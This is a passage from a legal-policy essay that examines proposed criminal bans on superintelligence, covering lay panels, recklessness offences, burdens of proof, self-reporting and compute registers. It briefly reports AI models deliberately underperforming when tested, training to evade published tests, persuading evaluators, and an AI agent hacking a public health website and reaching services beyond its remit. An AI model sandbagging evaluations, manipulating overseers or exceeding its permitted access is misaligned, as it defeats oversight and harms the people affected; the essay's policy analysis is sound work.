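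Jury service also offers some protection against lobbying. If officials draw the names shortly before the hearing and dismiss the members afterwards, a company has little time to find them, and the law can make trying to find them a crime. A standing committee of experts is much more exposed, because its members are publicly known for years and a developer can offer them grants or jobs without mentioning any vote. But keeping jurors' names secret would not stop a company from trying to influence the whole population. A developer with hundreds of millions of users could advertise to them, or train its chatbot to tell them that superintelligence is still far away.

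A sensible arrangement would have experts establish what a system can do and a public panel decide whether that amounts to superintelligence. Whoever summarised the technical findings would have great influence over the panel, so members would also need to hear from experts who disagreed with the summary. Lawyers for the developer and the regulator should be able to question all the experts.

### The question and the evidence

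Asking the panel the obvious question, "Is this system superintelligent?", lets each member choose a different standard and tempts them to answer "Should this system be legal?" instead. In polling released with the 2025 letter, 30% of US adults thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that it was safe and controllable, according to Transformer. If people who hold those views know that a yes will trigger a ban, they have a reason to vote yes on any powerful system, while someone whose business depends on the system has a reason to vote no.

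A written standard helps a panel decide. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that surveys experts about the future, used one in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Its forecasts treat AGI as having arrived when most panelists agree that it exists. The panelists work from a demanding definition, which requires the system to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expected that agreement in 2050.

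Letting a representative panel decide works well enough for a survey, where a disputed verdict harms nothing except perhaps a forecasting score. The panelists are also partly predicting how they and their colleagues will vote, which is a slightly odd task for an expert but harmless in a survey. A criminal court could hardly overlook either problem.

A panel could also rate systems on a scale. Fortune (2024) describes one that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, with the levels "emerging", "competent", "expert", "virtuoso" and "superhuman". A system at the top level outperforms all humans at a wide range of tasks, including some that no human can do. Panel members would not have to decide which humans to compare the system with, but they would still have to agree on what counts as a wide range.

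But the more exact the question, the more of the definition the drafters must write themselves. The panel then only finds facts, which is useful but loses most of the original appeal of using a panel. If the question is left open, the standard would also change over time, because people soon stop being impressed by what computers can do. A panel in 2030 might be unconcerned by a system that would have alarmed the same people in 2026.

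Whatever question the panel is asked, its members could not answer it just by chatting with the system for an afternoon. Most people cannot tell a brilliant proof from plausible nonsense, and the version on sale may refuse to show its most dangerous abilities. The panel would need results from independent testers who had worked with the strongest internal version, with its refusals removed, and sworn testimony from the staff who built it. Some of this evidence would have to stay secret, since it might include instructions for attacking computer systems. Members should probably not talk to the system at all, because if it were far better than humans at persuasion, it could sway their decision.

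Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, so a capable system might also do badly on purpose. A panel that saw only the poor scores would then vote no. Testers can partly counter this by training the model further on the task to see whether hidden ability appears. The law could also require the developer to explain any result that fell well short of what the size of the training run suggested. Neither method is reliable against a system cleverer than its testers. A no vote would therefore be weaker evidence than a yes vote, and the law should let regulators reopen it when new evidence appears.

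### How often two panels would disagree

Suppose that 55% of the population would call a system superintelligent after hearing the evidence. Officials draw 100 people at random, and a simple majority decides, so a yes needs at least 51 votes. If the members vote independently, the chance of a yes is the sum of the chances of getting exactly 51 votes, exactly 52 and so on up to 100:

P(yes) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.55ᵏ × 0.45¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 51 to 100, which is about 0.82.

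Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k members vote yes. Nearly one panel in five would clear the system even though most of the public would not. Two independent panels would disagree about 30% of the time (2 × 0.82 × 0.18). The verdict would depend far too much on chance for a crime that could carry life imprisonment.

The table shows what happens with a larger panel or a two-thirds rule, both for this system and for one that 70% of the public would call superintelligent.

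| Panel and rule | Chance of yes at 55% support | Two panels disagree | Chance of yes at 70% support | Two panels disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, majority | 82% | 30% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 people, majority | 99.9% | 0.2% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 100 people, two-thirds | 1% | 2% | 78% | 34% |
| 1,000 people, two-thirds | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 99% | 2% |

A panel of 1,000 would almost eliminate the effect of chance at 55% support, but it is too large to hold a discussion and would have to split into small groups, each with its own access to secret evidence. The two-thirds rule mostly moves the problem to a different level of support, because any rule is unreliable when public support is close to its threshold. Under that rule, panels of 100 would reliably clear the system with 55% support, but they would disagree with one another about a third of the time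 over the system with 70% support.

The choice of threshold should depend on which mistake is worse. A two-thirds vote seems a reasonable requirement before the state destroys a product or sends anyone to prison. Requiring a majority for a pause of a few months seems reckless, because pausing a harmless system does little harm compared with missing a real superintelligence. A statute could make the developer stop if a third of the members voted yes, then have a larger panel consider the case and apply the permanent ban only if two-thirds of that panel voted yes.

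The calculation also assumes that members do not influence one another, but panels exist partly so that they can talk. If everyone followed the first person to speak, a panel of 100 would vote yes 55% of the time, just as a panel of one would, and two panels would disagree about half the time. Secret ballots and small discussion groups would reduce this influence, but probably not enough to match the figures in the table.

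### What obscenity juries can tell us

American courts have tolerated this sort of inconsistency for decades. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a jury in an obscenity case considers whether the average person, "applying contemporary community standards", would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex. In October 1990, a jury in Broward County, Florida, convicted a record-shop owner of obscenity for selling an album by the rap group 2 Live Crew. Later that month, another jury in the same county acquitted members of the group, who had performed songs from the album at a nightclub. The juries judged different acts and heard different evidence, but the verdicts may also have depended on who sat on each jury.

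The comparison makes panels look more suitable than they are, because a jury judging whether a work offends a community answers a different kind of question. Offence depends on what the community's members think, so it is sensible to ask a jury drawn from them. Whether a system can outperform every human scientist is a fact independent of opinion. A panel of a million people would measure public opinion almost perfectly and could still be wrong about the system.

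This limit already exists in obscenity law. Under the *Miller* test, a work is obscene only if it also lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. In *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), the Supreme Court held that jurors must not decide that part by community standards, because a work's value does not vary with local opinion. A panel on superintelligence would have the strongest claim to decide the parts of the definition that are matters of convention, such as how many fields count as "essentially all" or how much better than humans counts as "far" better. It would have a much weaker claim to decide what the system can do.

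### Appeals and past conduct

A developer that loses will want another vote. With 55% support and panels of 100, one panel clears the system 18% of the time. If the developer can appeal every yes to a new panel and a single clearance is enough, its chance of being cleared rises to about 33% with two panels and about 45% with three. Regulators could likewise resubmit a system until some panel voted yes. Appeals should therefore go to judges, who would ask whether officials chose the members fairly and showed them the right evidence. A new panel should sit only if the judges found a serious error or somebody produced new evidence.

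Judges would also need the power to overturn absurd verdicts. In *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a cinema manager who had shown *Carnal Knowledge*, a mainstream film. The justices watched it and concluded that no jury could properly find it patently offensive. A court could similarly overturn a panel's verdict against a company whose system only plays chess.

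A panel's finding that a system is superintelligent should apply only to later conduct. If it applied retroactively, a developer could become a criminal by wrongly guessing how 100 panel members would vote, which would be very hard to reconcile with the rule that people must have fair notice of what is criminal. American defendants also have a right to have the trial jury decide every element of the offence, so a separate panel could not simply tell the jury that the defendant's system was already superintelligent at the time of the conduct. Drug law avoids this problem because officials list heroin in advance, so the jury decides only whether the defendant sold it, not whether it belongs on the list.

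But under a rule that protects past conduct, the first company to build a superintelligence would have committed no offence, because no panel could have ruled on a system that did not yet exist. If the ban's supporters are right about the danger, a ruling that applies only to later systems may come too late.

### Judging systems in advance

One way to close the gap is to have the panel review a developer's plans for a training run, and allow it to start only if they predict that the result would not be superintelligent. This depends on the panel being good at forecasting, and the evidence on that is not encouraging. Another of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 reports, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Panel members who expected AGI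 around 2050 would presumably approve almost any training run planned for 2027.

Asking panel members about risk would be safer than asking for their best guess. Each member could estimate the probability that the run would produce a superintelligence, and the regulator could refuse permission if the median estimate exceeded, say, 1%. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 can still think there is a 2% chance that a run next year will produce a superintelligence. People are bad at telling 1% from 0.1%, though, so the result would depend heavily on how officials presented the question.

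A panel could instead decide beforehand which test results would count. For example, it might rule that any system is superintelligent if it outperforms the leading human specialists in 20 named fields, under specified test conditions. A developer could then check its own models during training and stop before they reached that threshold. This is the best answer to the complaint that nobody can predict a panel's verdict. Tax authorities do something similar when they tell a company how they will treat a planned transaction. However, developers could train their models to evade a published test, so officials would have to keep some of the questions secret and replace them often.

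The industry may need a judge of this kind even without a ban. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up. Someone would have to decide where each step begins. If the laboratories decided, they would have the same conflict of interest that OpenAI had when only it could declare AGI.

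Drug control shows how a committee can rule on a whole class of things that do not exist yet. In Britain, ministers must consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs before they change the list of controlled drugs. The list includes generic definitions that cover whole families of molecules, including molecules that nobody has made. An AI panel could similarly rule on all systems trained by a certain method above a certain size. But a 2016 definition aimed at synthetic cannabis also covered many compounds that pharmaceutical researchers used for unrelated work, and the government narrowed it in 2019. AI drafters should expect to make worse mistakes, because they lack the settled language that chemists have for describing molecules.

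Drug laws also differ in how much power they give experts over the final decision. British ministers must consult the Advisory Council but need not follow its advice. In 2009 they moved cannabis into a more serious class against that advice, and later that year the Home Secretary dismissed the council's chairman, David Nutt, after he publicly criticised the government's drug policy. American law gives the experts more power. Under the ordinary procedure, the attorney general cannot put a drug on the controlled list if the health department recommends against it.

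The American rule protects people from a ban that the science does not support. For superintelligence, it might be better to stop ministers from lifting the ban on their own. A government could add a class of systems to the banned list without the panel's consent, at least temporarily, but would need that consent to remove one. Otherwise, a minister who wanted a national champion in AI could legalise a banned class by ignoring the panel.

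## Intentional and reckless development

Once a statute or a panel has settled which systems count as superintelligent, a court still has to decide who deserves punishment for building one. The simplest ban, covering only people who meant to build one, would miss most of the likely culprits. For example, a laboratory might train a larger model on more code because it wants to sell a better programming assistant. If the model turned out to be able to overpower the state, the laboratory could say that it was building something else. This would often be true, since training can produce abilities that nobody planned. A laboratory that did mean to build superintelligence could make the same claim and rename its projects to support it.

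A ban with no mental element would catch both laboratories, but it would also imprison people who had taken every sensible care. Companies would train fewer large models if each large training run put their directors at risk of prison, but a company that built a superintelligence by accident would have a strong reason to hide it. English courts are also reluctant to accept serious crimes without fault. In *Sweet v Parsley* (1970), the House of Lords held that courts should presume that Parliament meant to require a guilty mind, and quashed the conviction of a teacher whose tenants had smoked cannabis in a farmhouse without her knowledge.

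Liability without fault is more common in civil law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce examined liability for AI under English private law and, according to Pinsent Masons, included product liability among the ways a business might have to pay for AI harms regardless of fault. A legislature could similarly have officials destroy any superintelligent system, even one built innocently, but reserve prison for people at fault.

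### The two offences in section 7

Section 7 of ControlAI's draft makes it an offence to intentionally engage in activities "designed to develop, or facilitate the development of," a superintelligent system. It creates a separate offence of carrying out activities with "reckless disregard" for the risk of developing such a system or facilitating its development.

Neither offence requires a finished system. Prosecutors could charge a laboratory in its first month, even if its method would never have worked. Section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006 is a precedent, since it punishes any conduct in preparation for terrorism with up to life imprisonment. But that offence requires proof that the accused intended to commit terrorism or to help someone else commit it. ControlAI's draft is less clear about what a developer must intend, because "intentionally" describes how the person engages in the activities,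 while "designed" describes the activities. An engineer who writes code for a secret superintelligence project, thinking it is a tax program, arguably fits those words. A court would probably follow *Sweet v Parsley* and require proof that she knew the project's purpose, but an offence this serious should state that requirement explicitly.

The draft also extends the intentional offence to some people who have never thought about superintelligence. Under section 7(2), work designed to materially improve a precursor skill, such as hacking without human direction, counts as facilitating superintelligence. So does work on a precursor accelerant, such as automated AI research. This rule covers laboratories that claim to be building something else. Prosecutors need only show that a laboratory meant to make its model better at hacking, which they could prove fairly easily from training records.

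The rule's obvious drawback is that it also covers defensive work. A firm that protects hospitals by training a model to find holes in their networks autonomously has designed its work to improve a precursor skill. It therefore commits the same offence as a company that sets out to build something that can defeat the army. A developer whose model gets better at hacking by accident, because the developer skipped a required precaution, may face only a fine. That distinction makes sense for biological weapons but much less for defensive security, where licensing would work better than prosecution.

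Section 7(3) then removes three defences to the intentional offence: that the developer hoped to produce benefits, that it followed a voluntary code, and that the work was an adjunct to research for other purposes. Without these exclusions, every laboratory would claim a beneficial aim such as curing cancer, and the industry could exempt itself by publishing a safety policy. Excluding the first defence is less harsh than it looks, because good motives rarely excuse an intentional crime, such as robbing a bank to give the money to charity.

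These exclusions do not apply to the reckless offence. The expected benefits could matter there, because a jury must decide whether a reasonable person would have taken the risk. For example, a surgeon may do things to a patient that would be reckless without an expected medical benefit.

### What counts as reckless

Under Section 8, a person is reckless if two conditions are met. First, there was a substantial risk that their activities could develop superintelligence or facilitate its development. Second, they failed to give that risk "due consideration" or went ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so.

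The draft does not say how large a risk must be to count as substantial, and the answer may depend on how severe the harm would be. If a system would kill everyone in Britain, about 69 million people, a 1% chance of building it would amount to 690,000 expected deaths, and a jury could reasonably call that risk substantial. The word "could" lowers the bar further, because the prosecution needs to prove only a risk that the activities could have the forbidden result. Including facilitation lowers it again, because a university researcher who publishes a cheaper training method takes some risk that somebody will use it to build a superintelligence.

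The second part departs from ordinary English criminal law. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop and left, expecting the flames to go out. The fire spread and did about £1 million of damage. The trial judge had to apply a rule from *R v Caldwell* (1982), under which a person who gave no thought to an obvious risk was reckless, even a child who would not have seen it. The House of Lords quashed the convictions and abandoned the rule. Under *R v G*, defendants are reckless about a result only if they are aware of a risk that it will happen and taking that risk is unreasonable in the circumstances known to them.

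Section 8 brings back much of the *Caldwell* rule by punishing a failure to consider the risk. It also closes a gap in that rule, which arguably did not cover someone who had considered a risk and wrongly decided there was none. The draft requires "due" consideration, so a five-minute discussion at the end of a board meeting would probably not be enough.

In one respect the draft is more lenient than the test in *Caldwell*. Under that test, the High Court held in *Elliott v C* (1983) that a 14-year-old girl with learning difficulties had been reckless because a reasonable adult would have seen the danger. Section 8 would compare defendants, whether students or large AI companies, with someone who has the same knowledge. This makes the unfairness that troubled the judges in *R v G* much smaller, and most people will have less sympathy for a board of directors than for the 11-year-old defendant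 in that case.

In American law, as in *R v G*, recklessness generally requires awareness of the risk. Under the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, people are reckless if they consciously disregard a "substantial and unjustifiable risk" and doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave. Someone who should have noticed the risk but did not is only negligent. The Code does not bind federal courts, but the Supreme Court described recklessness in much the same way in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023).

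The American bill penalizes reckless violations as well as intentional ones, which Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) lists among its problems. According to Tom's Guide, the penalties apply to "certain company decisionmakers" and to individuals with no company affiliation. Unless the bill gives "recklessly" a special meaning, a federal judge would probably require proof that the defendant was aware of the risk. A director who, through carelessness, never thought about superintelligence could then avoid punishment in the United States but face a life sentence in Britain.

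Requiring awareness may not protect American developers much, though, because the bill also bans systems with any of six listed precursor traits. The first, as Reason quotes it, is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The sponsors have said in a press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. This does not prove that a particular model has the trait, and a court might decide that "automate" means doing the whole job. But a developer who had read the press release could hardly claim to be unaware of the possibility.

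The best argument for ControlAI's wider test is that a rule based on awareness gives companies a reason not to test. Testing costs money and may produce an alarming result, while a company that never tests can later say it did not know of the danger. Courts in both countries can deal with people who deliberately avoid learning about a danger, but it is much harder to prove that a company had this motive than to prove that it did not test.

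English law also punishes some very careless conduct with up to life imprisonment. Drivers can get that sentence for causing death by dangerous driving, even if they did not realise how badly they were driving. But somebody must have died, and the driving must have fallen far below the standard of a competent and careful driver. Section 8 requires neither harm nor conduct far below the standard of a reasonable developer. Adding a "far below" requirement would keep most of the section's deterrent effect and spare developers who make an ordinary misjudgement.

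### Three developers

Consider three imaginary British companies, Summit, Workbench and Lantern.

Summit announces on its website that it will build superintelligence. Its business plan describes a system that could take over any institution, including the armed forces, and run it without human help. Prosecutors would charge Summit with the intentional offence. Its first model can barely book a train ticket, but that would not matter because section 7 punishes the activity. Summit could not rely on its plans to cure cancer or its published safety code as a defence. Its best argument would be that "superintelligence" on its website does not mean the system defined in section 3, but the business plan makes that hard to believe. If the plan had promised only "a genius in every laboratory", the jury's decision would be much harder.

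Workbench trains a general model for office work. Halfway through, a routine test shows that the model can break into a practice network by itself, which the previous version could not do. The head of testing recommends stopping. The chief executive reads the report and orders the team to finish, because a rival is about to release its own model. Workbench did not set out to improve hacking, so the intentional offence does not apply, but the reckless one probably does. The improvement in hacking triggers a presumption of substantial risk, and section 8(4) requires the court to consider any failure to act on warnings or test results.

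The chief executive would reply, "I knew it was good at hacking. I never imagined it could become superintelligent." If the jury thought this might be true, it would have to acquit under *R v G* or the Model Penal Code. It could still convict under section 8 if a reasonable company with the same report would have stopped.

Lantern takes every prescribed precaution, tests its model at each stage and sees nothing unusual, but the finished system meets the definition in section 3. The presumption applies to Lantern too, because the finished system is much better at hacking. The result of the training therefore counts as evidence that the training was risky, although every test had suggested otherwise. A jury should still acquit, because Lantern considered the risk and a reasonable developer with the same test results would have carried on.

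Lantern's directors might fear conviction, because nothing in section 8 makes full compliance a defence, and the factors it lists mention only precautions beyond the prescribed ones. The jurors would also know that the training run had produced a machine capable of defeating the army, which would make the run look much riskier to them.

The table adds two variations on Workbench to show where the three legal tests differ.

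| Developer | ControlAI's draft | English law since *R v G* | Model Penal Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | Guilty of the intentional offence | Intent, so recklessness is unnecessary | Purpose, so recklessness is unnecessary |
| Workbench: the chief executive read the report but never thought of superintelligence | Probably guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Workbench: nobody read the report | Probably guilty | Not guilty, unless they avoided it on purpose | Not guilty, unless they avoided it on purpose |
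| Workbench: the chief executive saw a small risk of superintelligence and carried on | Guilty if the risk was "substantial" and a reasonable person would have stopped | Guilty if taking the risk was unreasonable | Guilty only if the risk was substantial and ignoring it was a gross deviation |
| Lantern | Probably not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

### Which precautions count

Under section 8(4), the court must consider a developer's extra precautions, except to the extent that the developer designed them to manage the risks of a superintelligent system rather than to prevent its development. The court would therefore consider the removal of hacking manuals from the training data, or a rule to end the training run once the model reached a certain test score. If Workbench had kept its model in a sealed data centre, with guards at the door and a switch that cut the power, it would get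 no credit for those measures.

This exception follows from the reason for the ban. ControlAI and Sobel believe that nobody would control a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods, so they don't think a sealed data centre excuses building one. The exception also stops companies from turning a ban into a set of safety standards. If containment were an excuse, every developer would argue that its own was good enough, and the jury would have to decide whether humans could control a superintelligence.

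Many measures can both prevent superintelligence and manage its risks. After a bad result on a test for hacking ability, a company might end the training run, which prevents superintelligence, or buy a stronger firewall, which only manages the risk. The phrase "to the extent" lets a court give partial credit, but engineers would have to record why they ran each test.

The exception could also lead companies to spend too little on containment, which is still useful if prevention fails. The drafters evidently think it might fail, since section 34 requires the government to prepare for the possibility that somebody has already built a superintelligent system. Containment would also have been useful in the incidents of July 2026. It would be reasonable to ignore containment when deciding guilt but consider it in sentencing. Section 17 seems to allow this, because it requires judges to consider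 steps to "prevent, limit or mitigate" the risk.

### Public statements as evidence

Summit's website is realistic. Safe Superintelligence, a company that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, announced that it had one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence. Meta named its AI division Superintelligence Labs in 2025. In both English and American courts, prosecutors can generally use defendants' own statements against them. Statements from before the ban could also be evidence in a prosecution for conduct after it, because a goal that a company announced in 2025 and never dropped helps show what it was doing in 2027.

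A name or a slogan would rarely prove intent by itself. Meta has used "personal superintelligence" to mean an assistant that helps people pursue their own goals, which does not suggest a system able to neutralise the police. Prosecutors might argue that anything far more capable than humans would have that ability whether or not the company wanted it to. English law gives them some support in *R v Woollin* (1998), under which a murder jury may find that a defendant intended death or serious injury if it was virtually certain to result from the defendant's actions and the defendant knew that. But few people are virtually certain about the outcomes of AI development, and "designed to develop" suggests that the draft requires a purpose anyway.

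Warnings from the industry are better evidence of recklessness than of intent, because someone who warns of a danger is aware of it and presumably does not want it to happen. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. But his statement is about AI in general, and a prosecutor must prove a risk from particular activities. A chief executive could consistently believe that AI might someday destroy humanity and that next month's model will not, so a general warning may not show awareness of the specific risk.

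Second-hand accounts are even weaker evidence. Miotti quotes the former Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon, who claimed when he resigned that those working on superintelligence think it might kill everyone before the end of the decade. A court would want to know which people he meant, what they had said and whether they had worked on the model in question.

Section 8(4) also makes it relevant whether a risk was foreseeable, and warnings from outside the industry could help to show that it was. The House of Lords Library quotes a speech by MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, about autonomous AI systems that might evade human control. He said he was not forecasting a Hollywood film, but that "it would be reckless to ignore the potential for it to cause harm". Although he was not using "reckless" in its legal sense, a British developer would struggle to argue after such a warning that the danger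 was unforeseeable.

A company's broken promises might be more damaging in court than warnings. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders points out that Meta and OpenAI said they would stop development if their technology became too dangerous to operate, and that Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Such a promise shows that the company recognized that continuing could become wrong at some point. If its own tests later showed that it had passed that point and it continued, a jury could easily conclude that it had knowingly taken the risk.

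If prosecutors relied on public statements to prove intent or recklessness, company lawyers would tell chief executives to stop warning the public, stop making promises and remove "superintelligence" from company names. Prosecutors would do better to rely on internal records that a company needs to function, such as records of the abilities it rewarded in training and the test scores it set as targets, and messages in which somebody decided to continue. Those records are also harder to dismiss as marketing.

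### Presumptions and the burden of proof

In *Woolmington v DPP* (1935), the House of Lords held that the prosecution must prove guilt, subject to exceptions such as those Parliament makes by statute. Parliament has made many such exceptions, which Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights now limits by protecting the presumption of innocence. In *Salabiaku v France* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that criminal laws may contain presumptions, but required states to keep them within reasonable limits that take account of what is at stake for the accused.

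Two presumptions in section 8 of ControlAI's draft would make the prosecution's job much easier. Under section 8(2), the court presumes a substantial risk of superintelligence if the person's activities resulted in a material improvement in a precursor skill, or were materially connected with one. Under section 8(3), breaching a prescribed precaution is enough to establish recklessness "in the absence of evidence to the contrary", if the breach happened at the time of the offence and was materially connected with the risk.

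Together, these presumptions could produce a conviction without direct evidence about superintelligence. Suppose the regulations required Workbench to filter hacking manuals from its training data, and it also failed to do that. The prosecution proves that the filter was missing and that its absence made the model better at hacking. If the defence offers no evidence, the jury may convict Workbench of recklessly risking a superintelligence, even if the model only improved from very poor to mediocre.

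Whether this is fair depends on which burden the defence must meet to rebut the presumptions. A defendant with an evidential burden need only point to some evidence that raises the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. A defendant with a legal burden must prove the point on the balance of probabilities, so a jury that finds it exactly as likely as not must convict.

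The leading British case on this difference is *R v Lambert* (2001). Police found two kilograms of cocaine in Steven Lambert's bag, and he said he had thought it was scrap gold. The drugs statute required him to "prove" that he had no reason to suspect otherwise. Most of the judges in the House of Lords thought that, under the Human Rights Act 1998, courts should read "prove" as imposing only an evidential burden. Otherwise, a jury might have to convict someone of a crime with a maximum life sentence despite a real doubt about whether he knew he was carrying drugs.

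Later cases have allowed legal burdens where the defendant knows the relevant facts best or the offence is less grave. In *R v Johnstone* (2003), the House of Lords let trade mark law require people dealing in counterfeit goods to prove that they reasonably believed the goods were lawful. In *Sheldrake v DPP* (2004), it accepted that a drunk person in charge of a car could have to prove that there was no likelihood of their driving it. But in a terrorism case decided together with *Sheldrake*, the judges voted three to two to reduce a legal burden to an evidential one. The offence was belonging to a banned organisation, and the majority worried that it could catch blameless people who would find it very hard to prove their innocence.

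Section 8(3) would probably survive, because "in the absence of evidence to the contrary" already looks like an evidential burden. Section 8(2) is more vulnerable. It contains no such words, so on its face the presumption might be impossible to rebut. It also presumes the answer to a disputed scientific question, which a developer can answer no better than the prosecution can. Given the life sentence, judges would very likely follow *Lambert* and let the defence rebut the presumption by producing some evidence, such as expert testimony that the model was nowhere near superintelligent. The drafters could avoid this litigation by adding the phrase from section 8(3) to section 8(2).

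### The defence in section 22

Section 22 is mainly about employees and others who contribute to an offence. If an individual takes part in activities that contribute to somebody else's offence, the section treats them as having committed it too. Read literally, this covers an electrician who wires a data centre for Summit, even if she does not know what the computers are for.

Her defence has three parts, and she must show all of them: that she did not intend to take part in activities that might amount to an offence or contribute to one, that she could not reasonably have known she was doing so, and that she took all reasonable steps to make sure she was not. Someone with no reason to suspect anything has no obvious reason to make enquiries, so an honest electrician who never asked what the building was for might meet the second requirement but fail the third.

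The defence does not cover companies, and it would be little help to Workbench's chief executive, who had read the test report. Anyone in his position who could meet it would usually not need it, because a person who could not reasonably have known of the risk was probably not reckless. It therefore matters most for junior staff and contractors, who are least able to find out what a project is for.

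"Show" normally suggests a legal burden. Prosecutors defending that reading could cite *R v Davies* (2002), in which the Court of Appeal allowed health and safety law to require an employer to prove that it had done everything reasonably practicable. People who choose to work in a dangerous industry can fairly be expected to check what they are doing, and they know best what checks they made. But the court reached its decision partly because Davies's offence carried no prison sentence. Section 22 applies to offences that carry life imprisonment and could easily apply to blameless people, so *Lambert* and the terrorism case are much closer precedents. A judge would probably require the electrician only to raise the defence and leave the prosecution to disprove it.

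A simpler rule would require the prosecution to prove that anyone charged with contributing to a project knew its purpose or was reckless about it. Senior managers could still bear the legal burden of proving that they took reasonable steps, at least where the only penalty was a fine.

### Reporting an accident

Lantern's directors now have a system that could defeat the police, and they must decide whom to tell. They must act quickly, because intentionally operating the system is a separate offence under section 9, and each further day counts as another offence. Section 23 requires the Home Secretary to set up a self-reporting regime for people in their position, so that fear of prosecution does not deter them from reporting accidental or unintended results.

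A company would be protected only if it could show that it had taken prescribed measures to avoid committing an offence. Lantern could show this, but it would probably have been acquitted anyway. Workbench could not, so it would gain more by hiding its test report than by handing it over. Section 23 also requires reduced liability for people who inform on somebody else before they come under investigation themselves, but not for a careless company that confesses. It should, because the government most needs reports from careless companies.

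Aviation offers a useful model. American pilots who report an inadvertent breach of the flying rules to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, although the protection does not cover deliberate breaches, crimes or accidents. An AI regime would also need a time limit, running from the discovery of the breach. An OpenAI agent hacked the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance plan, in June 2026, but the hack did not become public until late September, according to Global News. First reports can also be incomplete. OpenAI later acknowledged that its agents had reached four services besides Hugging Face, according to MeriTalk. The regime should therefore protect companies that correct an honest early report.

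The draft Act would come into force three months after Royal Assent, but the Home Secretary would have six months to write the self-reporting rules. A laboratory that made an alarming discovery in the fourth month might have to choose between staying silent and reporting it without protection. The rules on precautions have no deadline, so for a while developers could be liable for recklessness without knowing which precautions the government expected. Parliament could avoid both problems by delaying the recklessness offence until the regulations were ready.

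A more urgent problem is that Lantern could keep its system's weights if it reported an accident and escaped prosecution, because under section 17 a court orders their forfeiture only after a conviction. The Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction requiring Lantern to shut the system down, but this would last for at most six months before it needed renewal. The self-reporting rules should protect a company only if it stops the system immediately, secures all copies and lets officials supervise their destruction.

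## Computing power and data centres as precursors

An inspector can check compliance with a limit on compute by counting a developer's chips, which requires less judgement than a jury needs to decide whether the developer was reckless. The limit can also apply before training starts, without anyone having to predict what the finished system will be able to do.

Compute is expensive as well as countable. Sixteen H100s, a common AI chip from the American company Nvidia, cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains MIRI's draft agreement. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, and few companies can supply them. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's AI chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print the finest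 circuits. The chips also need buildings and a great deal of electricity. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They think the search may become quite difficult below about 100.

The other precursors are much harder to track, because a better training method can fit in an email and a model may learn to hack even if nobody trained it to.

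### From chips to FLOP

An H100 can do at most 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data, so 400 trillion (4 × 10¹⁴) useful operations a second is a reasonable working figure. A cluster of 1,000 chips then does 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, and a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁷) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days.

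Ten thousand chips would take 29 days if they worked together equally well. To tell how large a company's training runs are, a regulator therefore needs to know how long the chips spent on each run as well as how many chips the company has.

The law must also specify how to count operations. An H100 chip does about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and developers increasingly train with the shorter format. MIRI's draft counts the total operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot lower its count by switching formats.

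### Registers without a cap

ControlAI's British draft sets no limit on compute. Compute is a precursor resource under section 4, and section 12 lets the Home Secretary designate suppliers, giving priority to those with a significant share of the national supply. A designated supplier must keep a register of its customers, recording how much compute each one gets and, as far as the supplier knows, what it is for. It must also file regular returns showing its total capacity and the proportion that goes to each customer above a prescribed share. Any supplier, designated or not, must report a suspicion that someone is using its compute for an offence under the Act.

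This would be a cheap way to find out where Britain's AI chips are before deciding on a limit. But the returns measure a customer's share of one supplier's capacity, while the danger depends on the customer's total computing power. If the prescribed share were 5%, a developer renting 4% of the capacity of each of ten large suppliers would appear in none of the returns, but a small firm renting half of a tiny supplier's capacity would. Officials could find the developer by requesting all ten registers and adding up the entries, but they would need a reason to look. A reporting threshold based on an absolute amount of compute would work better than a percentage.

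The register would also miss training runs by developers that keep all their chips for their own use. The Home Secretary could designate such a developer, because the definition of a supplier includes anyone who "controls" compute. But the register covers only people to whom a supplier makes compute available, so the developer would have no customers to list. Its return would show its total capacity but not what it trained. The draft should require developers to report large training runs themselves.

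The draft sets no general limit on compute that a developer could look up beforehand, but the Home Secretary could still issue a suspension notice or an emergency direction to stop a particular company from using specified compute.

### A halt on building

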